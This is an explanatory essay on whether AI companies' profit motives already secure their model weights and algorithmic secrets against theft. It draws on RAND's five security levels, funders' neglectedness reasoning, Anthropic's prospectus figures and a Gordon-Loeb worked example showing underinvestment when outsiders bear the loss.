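# Whether AI companies' commercial incentives already take care of their security

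## What can be stolen, from whom it must be protected, and what "neglected" means

Security at AI companies includes protecting advanced AI models, and the methods for building them, from theft. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop frontier models, the most capable of their time. They have business reasons to prevent theft, since a rival with a copy of their model could sell the same product without having paid to develop it. Some people who give money or choose careers to reduce the risks from AI therefore conclude that the companies will prevent theft themselves, and that donations do more good elsewhere. Others reply that a company protects itself only against losses it would bear, while most of the harm from a stolen model could fall on other people. Both groups think theft is harmful, but they disagree about where additional money should go. To understand their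 disagreement, readers need to know what can be stolen, who might steal it, and how funders decide that a problem already has enough money.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A trained AI model is physically a very large file of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and afterwards they hold whatever it has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, explains that a thief would want this file above all because producing it takes huge amounts of data and computing, and a good deal of know-how. RAND put the computing for OpenAI's GPT-4 at thousands of processor-years. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

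Whoever copies the finished weights skips all of that. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On these 2024 figures, the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, but might be able to infer it from the file itself. A stolen copy runs on the thief's own machines, where the company can't monitor or restrict its use, and the company can't recall it. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, and cited incidents at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in early 2024. None of this applies to a model whose weights the developer has deliberately published, because guarding copies of a public file achieves nothing.

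Frontier model weights run to terabytes, which helps defenders because an unusual transfer is easier to notice or block, and most employees who work with a model never need to read the whole file. But the business model makes protection harder, because customers expect to reach the model online at any hour. This limits how far a company can isolate the machines that hold the weights.

The other target for thieves is algorithmic secrets, the unpublished techniques and design know-how that make a model better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, calls them "algorithmic insights". It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using two-year-old methods would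 need roughly eight times as much computing power for the same result.

These secrets are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code on developers' laptops, internal documents, chat channels and the heads of researchers and executives. One conversation can be enough to pass them on. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence and careless talk as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means letting each person and each system see only a part. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

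### The five security levels

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery to armed break-in. It also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the corresponding class.

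| Level | Attacker it should stop | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication for access to accounts |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage of weights on servers only, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A software interface that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult |
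| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the system holding the weights |
| SL5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for all weights not in production use |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 has everything that SL1 to SL3 call for. RAND also asks for more independent layers of defence as the attacker improves (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), because it assumes a strong attacker will get through some of them. Protection against insiders starts only at SL3. A company could therefore meet SL2 in full and remain exposed to its own staff, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that stage.

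SL4 and SL5 differ less in who the attackers are than in how badly they want the file. RAND's SL4 attackers can mount operations of the relevant kind more than a hundred times a year. SL5 concerns the few targets that a leading state prioritizes, where it assigns a dedicated team and can combine hacking with recruited insiders and tampered supplies. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that someone could "plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach.

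The levels are benchmarks, which RAND describes as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and RAND leaves open which level any given model ought to have. The experts largely agreed on the contents of SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while at the other extreme some thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Implementing most of the measures on a list does not provide most of the protection, because a thief needs only one path to the weights. A forgotten, poorly guarded second copy can defeat excellent security around the first. When a company states that it has reached SL3, it is making a judgement based on fairly loose criteria, and a different security team could judge otherwise.

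The report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gives algorithmic secrets their own scale of insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, parallel to the one for weights. A company may reasonably aim for different levels on the two scales, for instance the fourth for weights and the second for secrets, if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. A single number for the company's security can hide that difference.

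### What makes a problem neglected

Funders and career advisers took up the subject early. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser, two staff members of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). They expected states to try to steal AI companies' intellectual property, and feared that theft would put advanced AI into malicious or incautious hands and speed up races between developers. Open Philanthropy had been looking for a security expert since February 2018 without finding one, and they predicted that security concerns specific to catastrophes would remain "under-addressed by default". In 2022 a member of Anthropic's security team, writing with an AI governance researcher, added that an AI project could manage ordinary criminals but would find state hackers extremely difficult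 to defend against. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, published *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* in 2023, and RAND's levels followed in 2024. By 2026 the same nonprofit, though an advocate for the field, had granted the sceptics a good part of their point. Its *AI security* calls jobs that resemble conventional cybersecurity "much less neglected" than work on catastrophic outcomes, though it finds very few firms working on defence against nation-states.

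"Neglected" has a technical sense in these discussions. It comes from a framework that rates problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives it in quantitative form (with "scale" and "solvability" as the names of the first two factors). Importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a doubling of current effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much money or labour the problem already receives: the less it gets, the more neglected it is. With suitable units the three multiply to the quantity that a donor wants to know:

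good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The intermediate units cancel. The last factor depends only on the existing budget. One more dollar is a larger percentage increase on $1 million than on $1 billion.

A low budget matters in this scheme because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the budget achieves about the same amount of progress. If so, the next dollar achieves a tenth as much when the budget is ten times as large. Neglectedness is therefore a proxy for how far returns have diminished, and the value of the next dollar also depends on the other two factors.

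A hypothetical example shows how misleading the proxy can be. Suppose problem A causes $1 billion of expected harm a year and receives $10 million in funding, while problem B causes $1 trillion and receives $1 billion. Suppose also that doubling either problem's funding would reduce its harm by a tenth.

- For A, an extra $10 million prevents $100 million of harm, a return of $10 per dollar.
- For B, an extra $1 billion prevents $100 billion of harm, a return of $100 per dollar.

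B has a hundred times the funding of A but still offers ten times the return, because it is a thousand times as large. So heavy spending on security by AI companies doesn't by itself show whether more would be worthwhile. The example depends on the assumption about tractability, though. If doubling B's funding removed only a thousandth of its harm, the return would fall to $1 per dollar and A would be the better choice.

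80,000 Hours separates direct effort, by people who set out to solve a problem, from indirect effort, by people who work on it for other reasons, such as an AI company protecting its revenue. Because indirect effort is hard to measure, 80,000 Hours usually leaves it out of the neglectedness score and instead lowers the tractability score, reasoning that profit-seeking firms will already have tried many of the promising approaches. Anyone who counts only philanthropic grants and concludes that AI security is neglected must therefore also lower its tractability score. A small budget is also a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. A security measure that companies leave undone may be a large opportunity if its benefits would go to people who do not pay them, but not if it would cost more than it could ever save anyone.

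The size of the budget also depends on how the problem is defined. Suppose a company spends $500 million a year on security, with $490 million for protection against criminals and $10 million for measures that only a state-level attacker would make necessary. A donor concerned about states should count the $10 million, plus whatever part of the rest also slows a state down. The essay *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes the general case for examining solutions separately, but concedes that solutions are more numerous than problems and harder to list. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and an advocate can make almost anything look underfunded by defining the category narrowly enough. Separating out defence against states is defensible because the attackers differ in kind and so do some of the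 measures. The importance estimate must then cover only the harm that would follow from theft by states.

### Wanting security, paying for it and having it

Much of the argument about AI companies' security conflates three claims: that the companies want security, that they spend on it, and that their security is adequate. Each claim needs its own evidence. A model's value to its owner is evidence that the owner wants to protect it, while budgets and security teams are evidence of spending. Judging adequacy requires evidence about what would happen if a particular attacker tried to breach the company's security.

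A company that wants security also has other goals, such as fast research and a product that is always available, and the stricter measures in RAND's upper security levels interfere with both. How much protection it adopts depends on how it weighs these goals, so it can strongly want security and still adopt only modest protection.

It is harder still to judge from a company's spending whether its security is adequate. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Spending on one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Better software defences, for example, do little to stop a bribed employee. Conversely, a small budget may be adequate for a model that could do little harm in anyone's hands.

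"Adequate" also needs a standard, and much of the dispute depends on which one is chosen. SL3 might be the right level for a company that counts only its own losses, but far too low for the same file once everyone else's losses are counted. RAND considers it reasonable for organisations to set their own security requirements when mainly their own economic well-being is at stake, but sees a difficulty when their security has "broad societal implications". A sceptic about funding can accept this and still hold that the two standards are close in practice, or that companies will move to higher security levels as their models become more dangerous. Those who want donors to pay must also show that money from outside the company can improve its protection, because otherwise inadequate protection is not a reason to give.

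## The objection: companies already have every reason to protect their models

The sceptics' case begins with ordinary business sense. In introducing an interview with Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, the makers of the 80,000 Hours Podcast thought it "a fair bet" that a business with a $100 million product does not want thieves to put it online for free. The sums have grown a great deal since then, which makes the point stronger. As an argument about where donors should send their money, it has five steps:

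1. Model weights and algorithmic secrets are among an AI company's most valuable assets.
2. Their theft would cost the company dearly.
3. The company has the money and talent to respond.
4. So the company will buy the security worth buying.
5. So an outside funder (a philanthropic donor, or a body it pays) adds little by spending on security there.

Premises 1 to 3 describe the company's position. The best public evidence for them comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

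### The value at stake and the means to protect it

Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the nine months to 30 September 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026), up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). At the offering price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued. The first day's trading raised that to about $2 trillion.

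Cash accounts for only about a sixth of this $1.5 trillion value. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it raised another $107.3 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares alongside it. Most of the rest depends on what investors expect the company to earn from its present and future models. A theft could destroy part of the lead over competitors that investors are paying for. It would not destroy all of the value that depends on future earnings, because a thief who copied the weights would not get the customers, the computing contracts or the staff who will build the next model.

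The cost of producing one set of weights is less clear. In its prospectus for potential shareholders, Anthropic says only that training a frontier model can cost "many millions of dollars", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026 alone. Those sums include the computing used to serve customers, so training one model must cost much less.

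*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, and only philanthropists would pay for training. The post also points out that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion even though, in the post's view, states could almost certainly steal models from the three leading companies. Perhaps the investors thought theft was less likely than that. Or perhaps they thought that a government with a stolen copy would not take many of OpenAI's customers, in which case premise 2 is much weaker for theft by states than for theft by competitors.

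Premise 3 seems true as far as money goes. The $500 million security budget in the earlier hypothetical would use less than half a percent of Anthropic's cash each year. Anthropic does have other demands on that cash. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Still, a company that can sign contracts on that scale can afford a large security team.

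It can also attract good security engineers. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, said in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that most of the best defensive security engineers work at technology companies such as Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI rather than in government. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people by the time of the talk. Anthropic can also draw on help from Amazon and Google, which rent it much of its computing and each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offering price.

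80,000 Hours is less optimistic about talent, finding that people with both security skills and AI expertise are relatively rare even inside frontier companies. A shortage of people limits how quickly a company can turn money into protection. Anthropic is also one of the richest developers. A smaller developer might have secrets just as useful to a thief but much less money to guard them.

### How a theft would cost the company money

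Competitors give AI companies the most direct commercial reason for security, and they already copy what they can. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and of training their own models on the answers. This technique, called distillation, lets a competitor acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and for a fraction of the money needed to develop them independently.

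Distillers use the ordinary product and don't need to steal weights, so the case shows how much rivals want the capabilities but is little evidence of how well Anthropic guards the weights. It also shows Anthropic defending its revenue. By October 2026 the company had restricted access to Claude's reasoning, the intermediate text the model produces before it answers. Anthropic said that distillers were now extracting 10 to 100 times less of this text, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Although Anthropic made this measurement itself, premise 4 predicts that a company would restrict access in this way.

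Business customers give companies another reason to protect their models. They send a model confidential material such as contracts and source code, so a cautious customer will want assurances about the supplier's security before signing. Mowshowitz mentions the "data retention issues" of Fable, an Anthropic model, when he discusses the company's slower growth in the third quarter, which suggests that customers do care how a supplier handles their data. Access controls and monitoring protect both customer files and model weights when the two are on the same systems. But customers worry mainly about their own files, and a customer whose files stay private has little reason to ask whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the model.

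A government has more reason to ask for protection against spies, and it has power over the company as both a buyer and a regulator. An agency that wants AI for sensitive work can make this protection a condition of the contract. That only works if the company wants the contract enough to accept the terms, and Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over military-use agreements. Regulation is harder to refuse. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), a summary of the prospectus, reports that the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026. Anthropic suspended all customers' access to the models until the department lifted the restrictions.

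Anthropic also warned investors that it could face regulatory action and lose business if it failed, or appeared to fail, to keep foreign states away from its technology. This matters for the puzzle in *Hot Take* because a theft by a foreign intelligence service could cost the company a great deal if the company's own government responded by restricting its sales, even if the service never competes for customers.

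Selling shares to the public adds pressure from investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the company's 335-page filing deals with risks, including theft of its models by states and by insiders, some of whom might be hired under a false identity. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Warning investors about theft doesn't protect the models' weights. The share price is a stronger incentive. Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, so a theft that lowered the price by 1% would cost their owners about $11 billion. Those owners include the co-founders, who must keep most of their shares for up to a year.

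Outside shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't force the company to spend more on security, because the co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote. The company also can't insure itself against the whole risk, which gives it more reason to prevent a loss. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

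Reputation is a less certain incentive. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That increases the total damage from a theft, but the careless company bears only part of it. A theft also harms a company's reputation only if people find out, and Ladish believes that most attacks by states go undetected.

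### An incentive that grows with the models

Sceptics can add that companies have more reason to spend on security as their revenue grows. Suppose a security measure costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious theft by one percentage point. It pays for itself if such a theft would cost the company more than $10 billion. That is four times Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, but less than a third of its revenue in the same months of 2026. A measure that seems too expensive one year can therefore seem affordable the next, even if the company's attitude to risk stays the same. 80,000 Hours also expects commercial demand for AI security to rise as the leading companies grow and new security policies take effect.

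Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 fits this prediction. It disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that pre-training of the next model would begin in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Customers kept their access to existing models, so the delay hurts Anthropic by making the next one arrive later. That harm could be considerable, because the leading American companies are often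 only a few months apart.

This is good evidence that a rich company will sometimes give up speed for security, but weaker evidence that it does so for profit. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve both the protection of the weights and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend), and he presented both as part of a higher standard of safety. Anthropic's directors must also weigh the company's public-benefit purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A company that cared only about profit might have started training in November.

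A model's rising value also attracts thieves. If an intelligence service puts more effort into stealing a model as it becomes more useful, the company has to spend more just to keep the chance of theft from rising. Ladish observes that ordinary software is much harder to break into than it was in 2000, but attackers' methods have improved at about the same pace. Security budgets can therefore grow quickly for years while the chance of theft by a state stays the same.

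### The strong form and the weak form

Premise 4 has a weak form and a strong form, with different implications for donors. The weak form is that companies will buy ordinary corporate security, meaning defences against criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. This corresponds roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale. The strong form is that they will buy all the security that is needed, including whatever would stop a state that badly wants the weights. A donor who accepts only the weak form has a reason not to pay for an AI company's routine monitoring, but could still fund research into defences against states. The conclusion that donors should leave the field altogether requires the strong form.

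Critics of the objection generally concede its weak form. Ladish says companies have incentives to secure their weights, which he calls "extremely valuable IP." He thinks these incentives might be enough for SL3, and for some companies perhaps SL4, but not for SL5. He believes the leading companies will need SL5 because the most capable states will probably make them priority targets. At the time of the talk, he guessed that most AI companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, so his concession was partly a forecast of protection that most of them did not yet have.

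The forecast could also turn out too pessimistic. Ladish guessed, in what he admitted was a rough estimate, that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any company that paid for it at a disadvantage against rivals that didn't. If much of the cost is fixed, such as the research needed to design secure hardware, SL5 would take a smaller share of the budget as a company grows. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier. A defender of the strong form could say that SL5 was out of reach for the companies of early 2024 and will be affordable for the companies of 2027. That argument needs evidence that the costs are fixed, and even then a company able to afford SL5 may not choose to buy it.

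80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction, and also regards conventional security work as much less neglected. It calls security "a crowded market", yet encourages founders to enter it and work on defence against states or on AI control (preventing an AI system from subverting the people and software that supervise it). It also suggests founding nonprofits to build "what the market won't". 80,000 Hours therefore accepts that commercial demand produces a lot of security, but assumes that this demand leaves predictable gaps.

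The strong form of this objection appears mainly in the work of people arguing against it. Ladish, for example, argues against it without attributing it to anyone. *Hot Take* agrees that a model is worth little to its developer if anyone can steal it. But it assumes that states can already steal models, and raises the concern that better security would encourage companies and countries to race by making investment safer.

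Premises 4 and 5 are therefore the contested ones, and much of the dispute arises because "worth buying" does not specify whose losses count. If only the company's losses count, premise 4 is close to a truism about any competent business, but premise 5 does not follow. Counting everyone's losses makes premise 5 more plausible, but premise 4 then holds only if the company's own losses are a good guide to everyone's. Premise 5 also assumes that donations would pay for things the company was going to buy anyway, or lead it to cut its own spending, and would not pay for defences that no single company has reason to develop.

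## How much security a profit-seeking company would buy

Premise 4 holds that a company will buy the security worth buying. Economists have a standard way to calculate how much that is when only the company's own money counts. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) modelled a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting a given set of information. Researchers still build on their model. For instance, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adapts it to attacks that arrive in clusters.

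### Spending until the last dollar saves a dollar

Gordon and Loeb had in mind information such as a customer list or a strategic plan. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, reads the term broadly enough to include algorithms and intellectual property, so the model can also describe model weights and algorithmic secrets. Four quantities enter the company's decision:

- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attempted theft succeeds if the company adds no protection.
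- L, the loss, is what a successful theft would cost the company, multiplied by the probability that anyone attempts one.
- z is the money the company spends on additional protection.
- S(z, v), the breach probability, is the probability that an attempt succeeds once the company has spent z.

The company already has some security staff and defences, so v is the risk that remains despite them. If z is zero, S equals v. Each additional dollar lowers S by less than the one before, and no amount of money brings S to zero. For an AI company, z should include the cost of slower research as well as salaries and equipment.

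Without new spending, the company expects to lose v × L. Spending z reduces this to S(z, v) × L, so the company's net benefit is:

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company gains by spending more for as long as the next dollar cuts its expected loss by more than a dollar. It should stop when

−S_z(z, v) × L = 1

where S_z is the change in the breach probability per extra dollar (a negative number, hence the minus sign). At that point the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. If even the first dollar would save less than a dollar, the company should add nothing.

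A larger loss always justifies more spending under this rule, but a higher vulnerability may not. In one of the two families of formulas for S that Gordon and Loeb worked through, very exposed information is so expensive to protect that the company does best to spend nothing on it. With a potential loss of $400,000 and their chosen value for how effective spending is, the firm spends only if its vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. Their example is a plan to sell part of a business, which may leak from so many employees and business contacts that even mild protection costs too much. Algorithmic secrets resemble that plan more than weights do, because many people know them. A company could therefore be rational in leaving its most exposed secrets the least protected.

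### A ceiling on sensible spending

For both families of formulas, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds a ceiling of 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss v × L. The expected loss is usually much smaller than the cost of an actual theft. If a theft would cost a company $10 billion and has a 20% chance of happening, the expected loss is $2 billion and the ceiling is $736 million. Gordon and Loeb stress that the best amount is often well below the ceiling.

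They left open whether the same ceiling applies to other formulas. Lelarge (2012) proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that it does whenever S is log-convex in spending, meaning that the percentage by which an extra dollar cuts the remaining risk never rises as spending increases. Independent layers of protection, each stopping a fixed share of the attempts that get past the others, behave roughly like this if the company buys the most cost-effective layers first.

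To prove the ceiling, let z* be the best spending and S* the breach probability that remains. At z*, one more dollar cuts the remaining risk by the fraction 1/(S*L). Log-convexity means that every earlier dollar cut the risk by at least that fraction, so the original vulnerability v must have been at least S* × e^u, where u = z*/(S*L). Rearranging gives z* ≤ vL × ue^(−u). Since ue^(−u) is at most 1/e, z* is at most vL/e.

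The ceiling can fail without log-convexity. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs cases that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions yet justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. Dropping one condition on the smoothness of S lets the figure approach 100%. His examples start from threats that a company can remove completely for a fixed sum, so the last dollars spent reduce the risk proportionally more than the first. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that large fixed costs can also make the ceiling fail. This matters for defence against state-level attackers if some measures achieve little until the rest are in place. The 37% figure is therefore useful for checking a budget for ordinary security, but it is a poor guide to what the most demanding protection is worth.

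### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real company's position. Suppose that a thief is certain to make an attempt, so that L is simply the cost of a successful theft. The vulnerability is 20%, and the breach probability follows one of Gordon and Loeb's simpler formulas:

S = v ÷ (az + 1)

The number a represents how effectively security spending reduces the risk of theft. With a = 10 per $1 billion, the first $100 million cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, and the next $100 million cuts it to 6.7%. A theft would cause a total loss of $100 billion, of which the company would bear $10 billion, its private loss.

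For this formula, the stopping condition becomes az + 1 = √(avL). If a company counts only its private loss, the right side is √20, or about 4.47, and the company spends $347 million. If it counts the total loss, the right side rises to √200, or about 14.14, and it spends $1.31 billion.

| | No extra spending | The company's choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $0 | $347 million | $1.31 billion |
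| Chance of theft | 20% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Expected private loss | $2 billion | $447 million | $141 million |
| Expected total loss | $20 billion | $4.47 billion | $1.41 billion |
| What the next dollar saves the company | $20 | $1 | $0.10 |
| What the next dollar saves everyone | $200 | $10 | $1 |

These figures partly support sceptics about funding. Although the company considers only its own loss, its $347 million removes more than three quarters of everyone's expected loss, and outsiders get most of that benefit without paying for it. But the company has no commercial reason to spend more. Raising its spending to $1.31 billion, the best level for everyone combined, would cost another $967 million and reduce the total expected loss by $3.06 billion. The company's share of that saving would be only $306 million, leaving it $661 million worse off.

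The amounts depend on the formula for S, and nobody knows the right formula for an AI company. Suppose instead that every $100 million halves the remaining risk. The company would then spend $379 million and leave a 1.4% chance of theft. The best amount for everyone would be $712 million, which would leave a 0.14% chance. The company spends almost the same amount under both formulas, but the remaining risk is about a third as large under the second.

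The example also bears on the claim that companies' incentives grow with their models. If the private and total losses both quadruple, the company spends more on security, but the expected total loss does not fall. Under the first formula, the company raises its spending to $794 million and halves the chance of theft, but the expected total loss still doubles, from $4.47 billion to $8.94 billion. If every $100 million of spending halves the risk, the company spends another $200 million and the expected total loss does not change. The expected total loss would fall only if protection became cheaper or more effective, or if the company bore a larger share of the loss.

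### What the next dollar saves everyone

The $10 in the table follows from a general result. A company that has spent up to its stopping point has made −S_z equal to 1 ÷ private loss. One more dollar of equally effective protection therefore saves everyone:

−S_z × total loss = total loss ÷ private loss

The result depends only on the ratio of total to private loss, not on the vulnerability, the formula for S or how much the company already spends. If two companies have the same ratio, the next dollar spent on security would save the same total amount at each, even if one has a security budget of $5 billion and the other $50 million. The size of the budget can therefore mislead funders. A company stops spending when the next dollar would save it only $1, and that point may be far short of where the next dollar would save everyone combined only $1.

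The same ratio can support the sceptics. If a theft does $10 billion of harm to the company and only $2 billion to outsiders, the next dollar spent on security prevents $1.20 of harm, and a donor could almost certainly find a better use for it. Premise 5 is then close to correct, even though the company ignores the harm to everyone else. The dispute therefore depends heavily on the size of the outside harm relative to the company's own loss.

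Multiplying a large grant by ten would also overstate how much it saves. In the example, the first extra $100 million saves about $817 million, but the saving per extra dollar falls to $1 by the time total spending reaches $1.31 billion. The average over the whole $967 million of extra spending is a little over $3 per dollar. The ratio also applies only to protection that adds to what the company would have bought anyway and is equally effective per dollar. If the company has bought none of a certain kind of protection because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar, the saving for everyone is less than the ratio. For example, when the ratio is ten, a measure that saves the company 5 cents per dollar would save everyone only 50 cents.

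Better protection at one company can also divert thieves to another, and *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extended the model to include this. Suppose half of the thieves whom one AI company keeps out go on to steal an equally capable model from a rival. The company still saves its full dollar, but everyone together saves about $5 instead of $10. If nearly all of them succeed elsewhere, the extra protection mainly changes which company suffers the theft. Diversion therefore weakens the case for paying to protect a single company much more than it weakens the case for a defence that every developer can adopt.

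### When the guard does not bear the loss

Gordon and Loeb left externalities, the costs that fall on people outside the decision, out of their 2002 model and named them as a subject for later work. They added them in 2015, with Lucyshyn and Zhou, in an article on private firms' underinvestment that forms part of the University of Maryland report *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*. The modified model adds outsiders' losses to the company's own. Where the 37% ceiling holds, it then applies to the total expected loss, so it rises by 37% of outsiders' expected loss. In the example, the ceiling rises from $736 million to $7.36 billion. This is only an upper limit, and the best amount to spend is $1.31 billion.

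Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in 2001 that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. One of his examples was "liability dumping", in which whoever runs a system passes the cost of its failures to somebody else. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Tyler Moore later described a field of research that had grown out of such observations. In another paper, quoted in the blog post *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), they say that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them does not bear the full cost of failure.

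Anderson and Moore's best-known case comes from banking. In the United States, a bank generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks usually got away with claiming that their systems were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. American banks therefore had a reason to secure their systems that British banks lacked. According to *The economics of information security* (2007), a blog post about the research, Britain later reversed its position on liability.

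In the model, American rules put the loss from fraud into the bank's own L, while British rules left much of it with customers. A law could similarly make AI companies pay outsiders for the harm from a theft. A company's private loss would then rise towards the total loss, and it would choose to buy more protection. The comparison is limited because a bank can refund a customer in full, but no company could compensate everyone for a catastrophe. Victims of card fraud can also see the loss on a bank statement and complain, whereas people harmed by a stolen model might never learn the source of the harm.

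Government economists have applied the argument to companies in general. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment" by private companies, and that companies in critical infrastructure may cause especially large harm to the wider economy. The underinvestment in the worked example is rational in this sense, because the company is careful and well informed and spends the amount that is best for its shareholders, even though that is only about a quarter of what would be best for everyone.

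### Evidence that companies spend too little

The theory predicts that a company will underinvest in security if a theft harms outsiders and the company ignores that harm. Showing that real companies do so, and by how much, is harder. Frequent breaches are weak evidence of underinvestment, because in Gordon and Loeb's model even a company that spends exactly the right amount accepts some risk. In the worked example, such a company loses its weights 4.5% of the time. Gordon and Loeb nevertheless cite a survey in which 91% of organisations had detected a security breach within the past year, with average losses of more than $2 million among those that gave an estimate. From this they inferred that it would "appear that many firms are not adequately investing".

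A proper test would measure what one more dollar of security would have saved, which requires knowing how the probability of a breach responds to spending. Gordon and Loeb called for research into whether organisations invest as their model recommends. Some studies address related questions. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, mention an analysis of Japanese municipalities that found significant correlations between their vulnerabilities and their security spending. This suggests that organisations respond to risk, but they could still spend too little, and municipalities are not profit-seeking companies. Farrow and Szanton used legal cases to estimate how much harm falls on outsiders and how much of it courts make companies pay for. This bears directly on the ratio of total to private loss, although court cases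 cover only harms that somebody noticed and could trace to a defendant.

The comparison between American and British banks is the closest thing to an experiment, because the businesses are similar but the rules about who pays for card fraud are opposite. But the two countries' banks differ in other ways too, and card fraud is a frequent and fairly small crime. The case that AI companies underinvest in security therefore rests more on theory than on measurement. Modest assumptions are enough to establish in theory that there is some underinvestment, but not that it is large.

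### Attackers who respond

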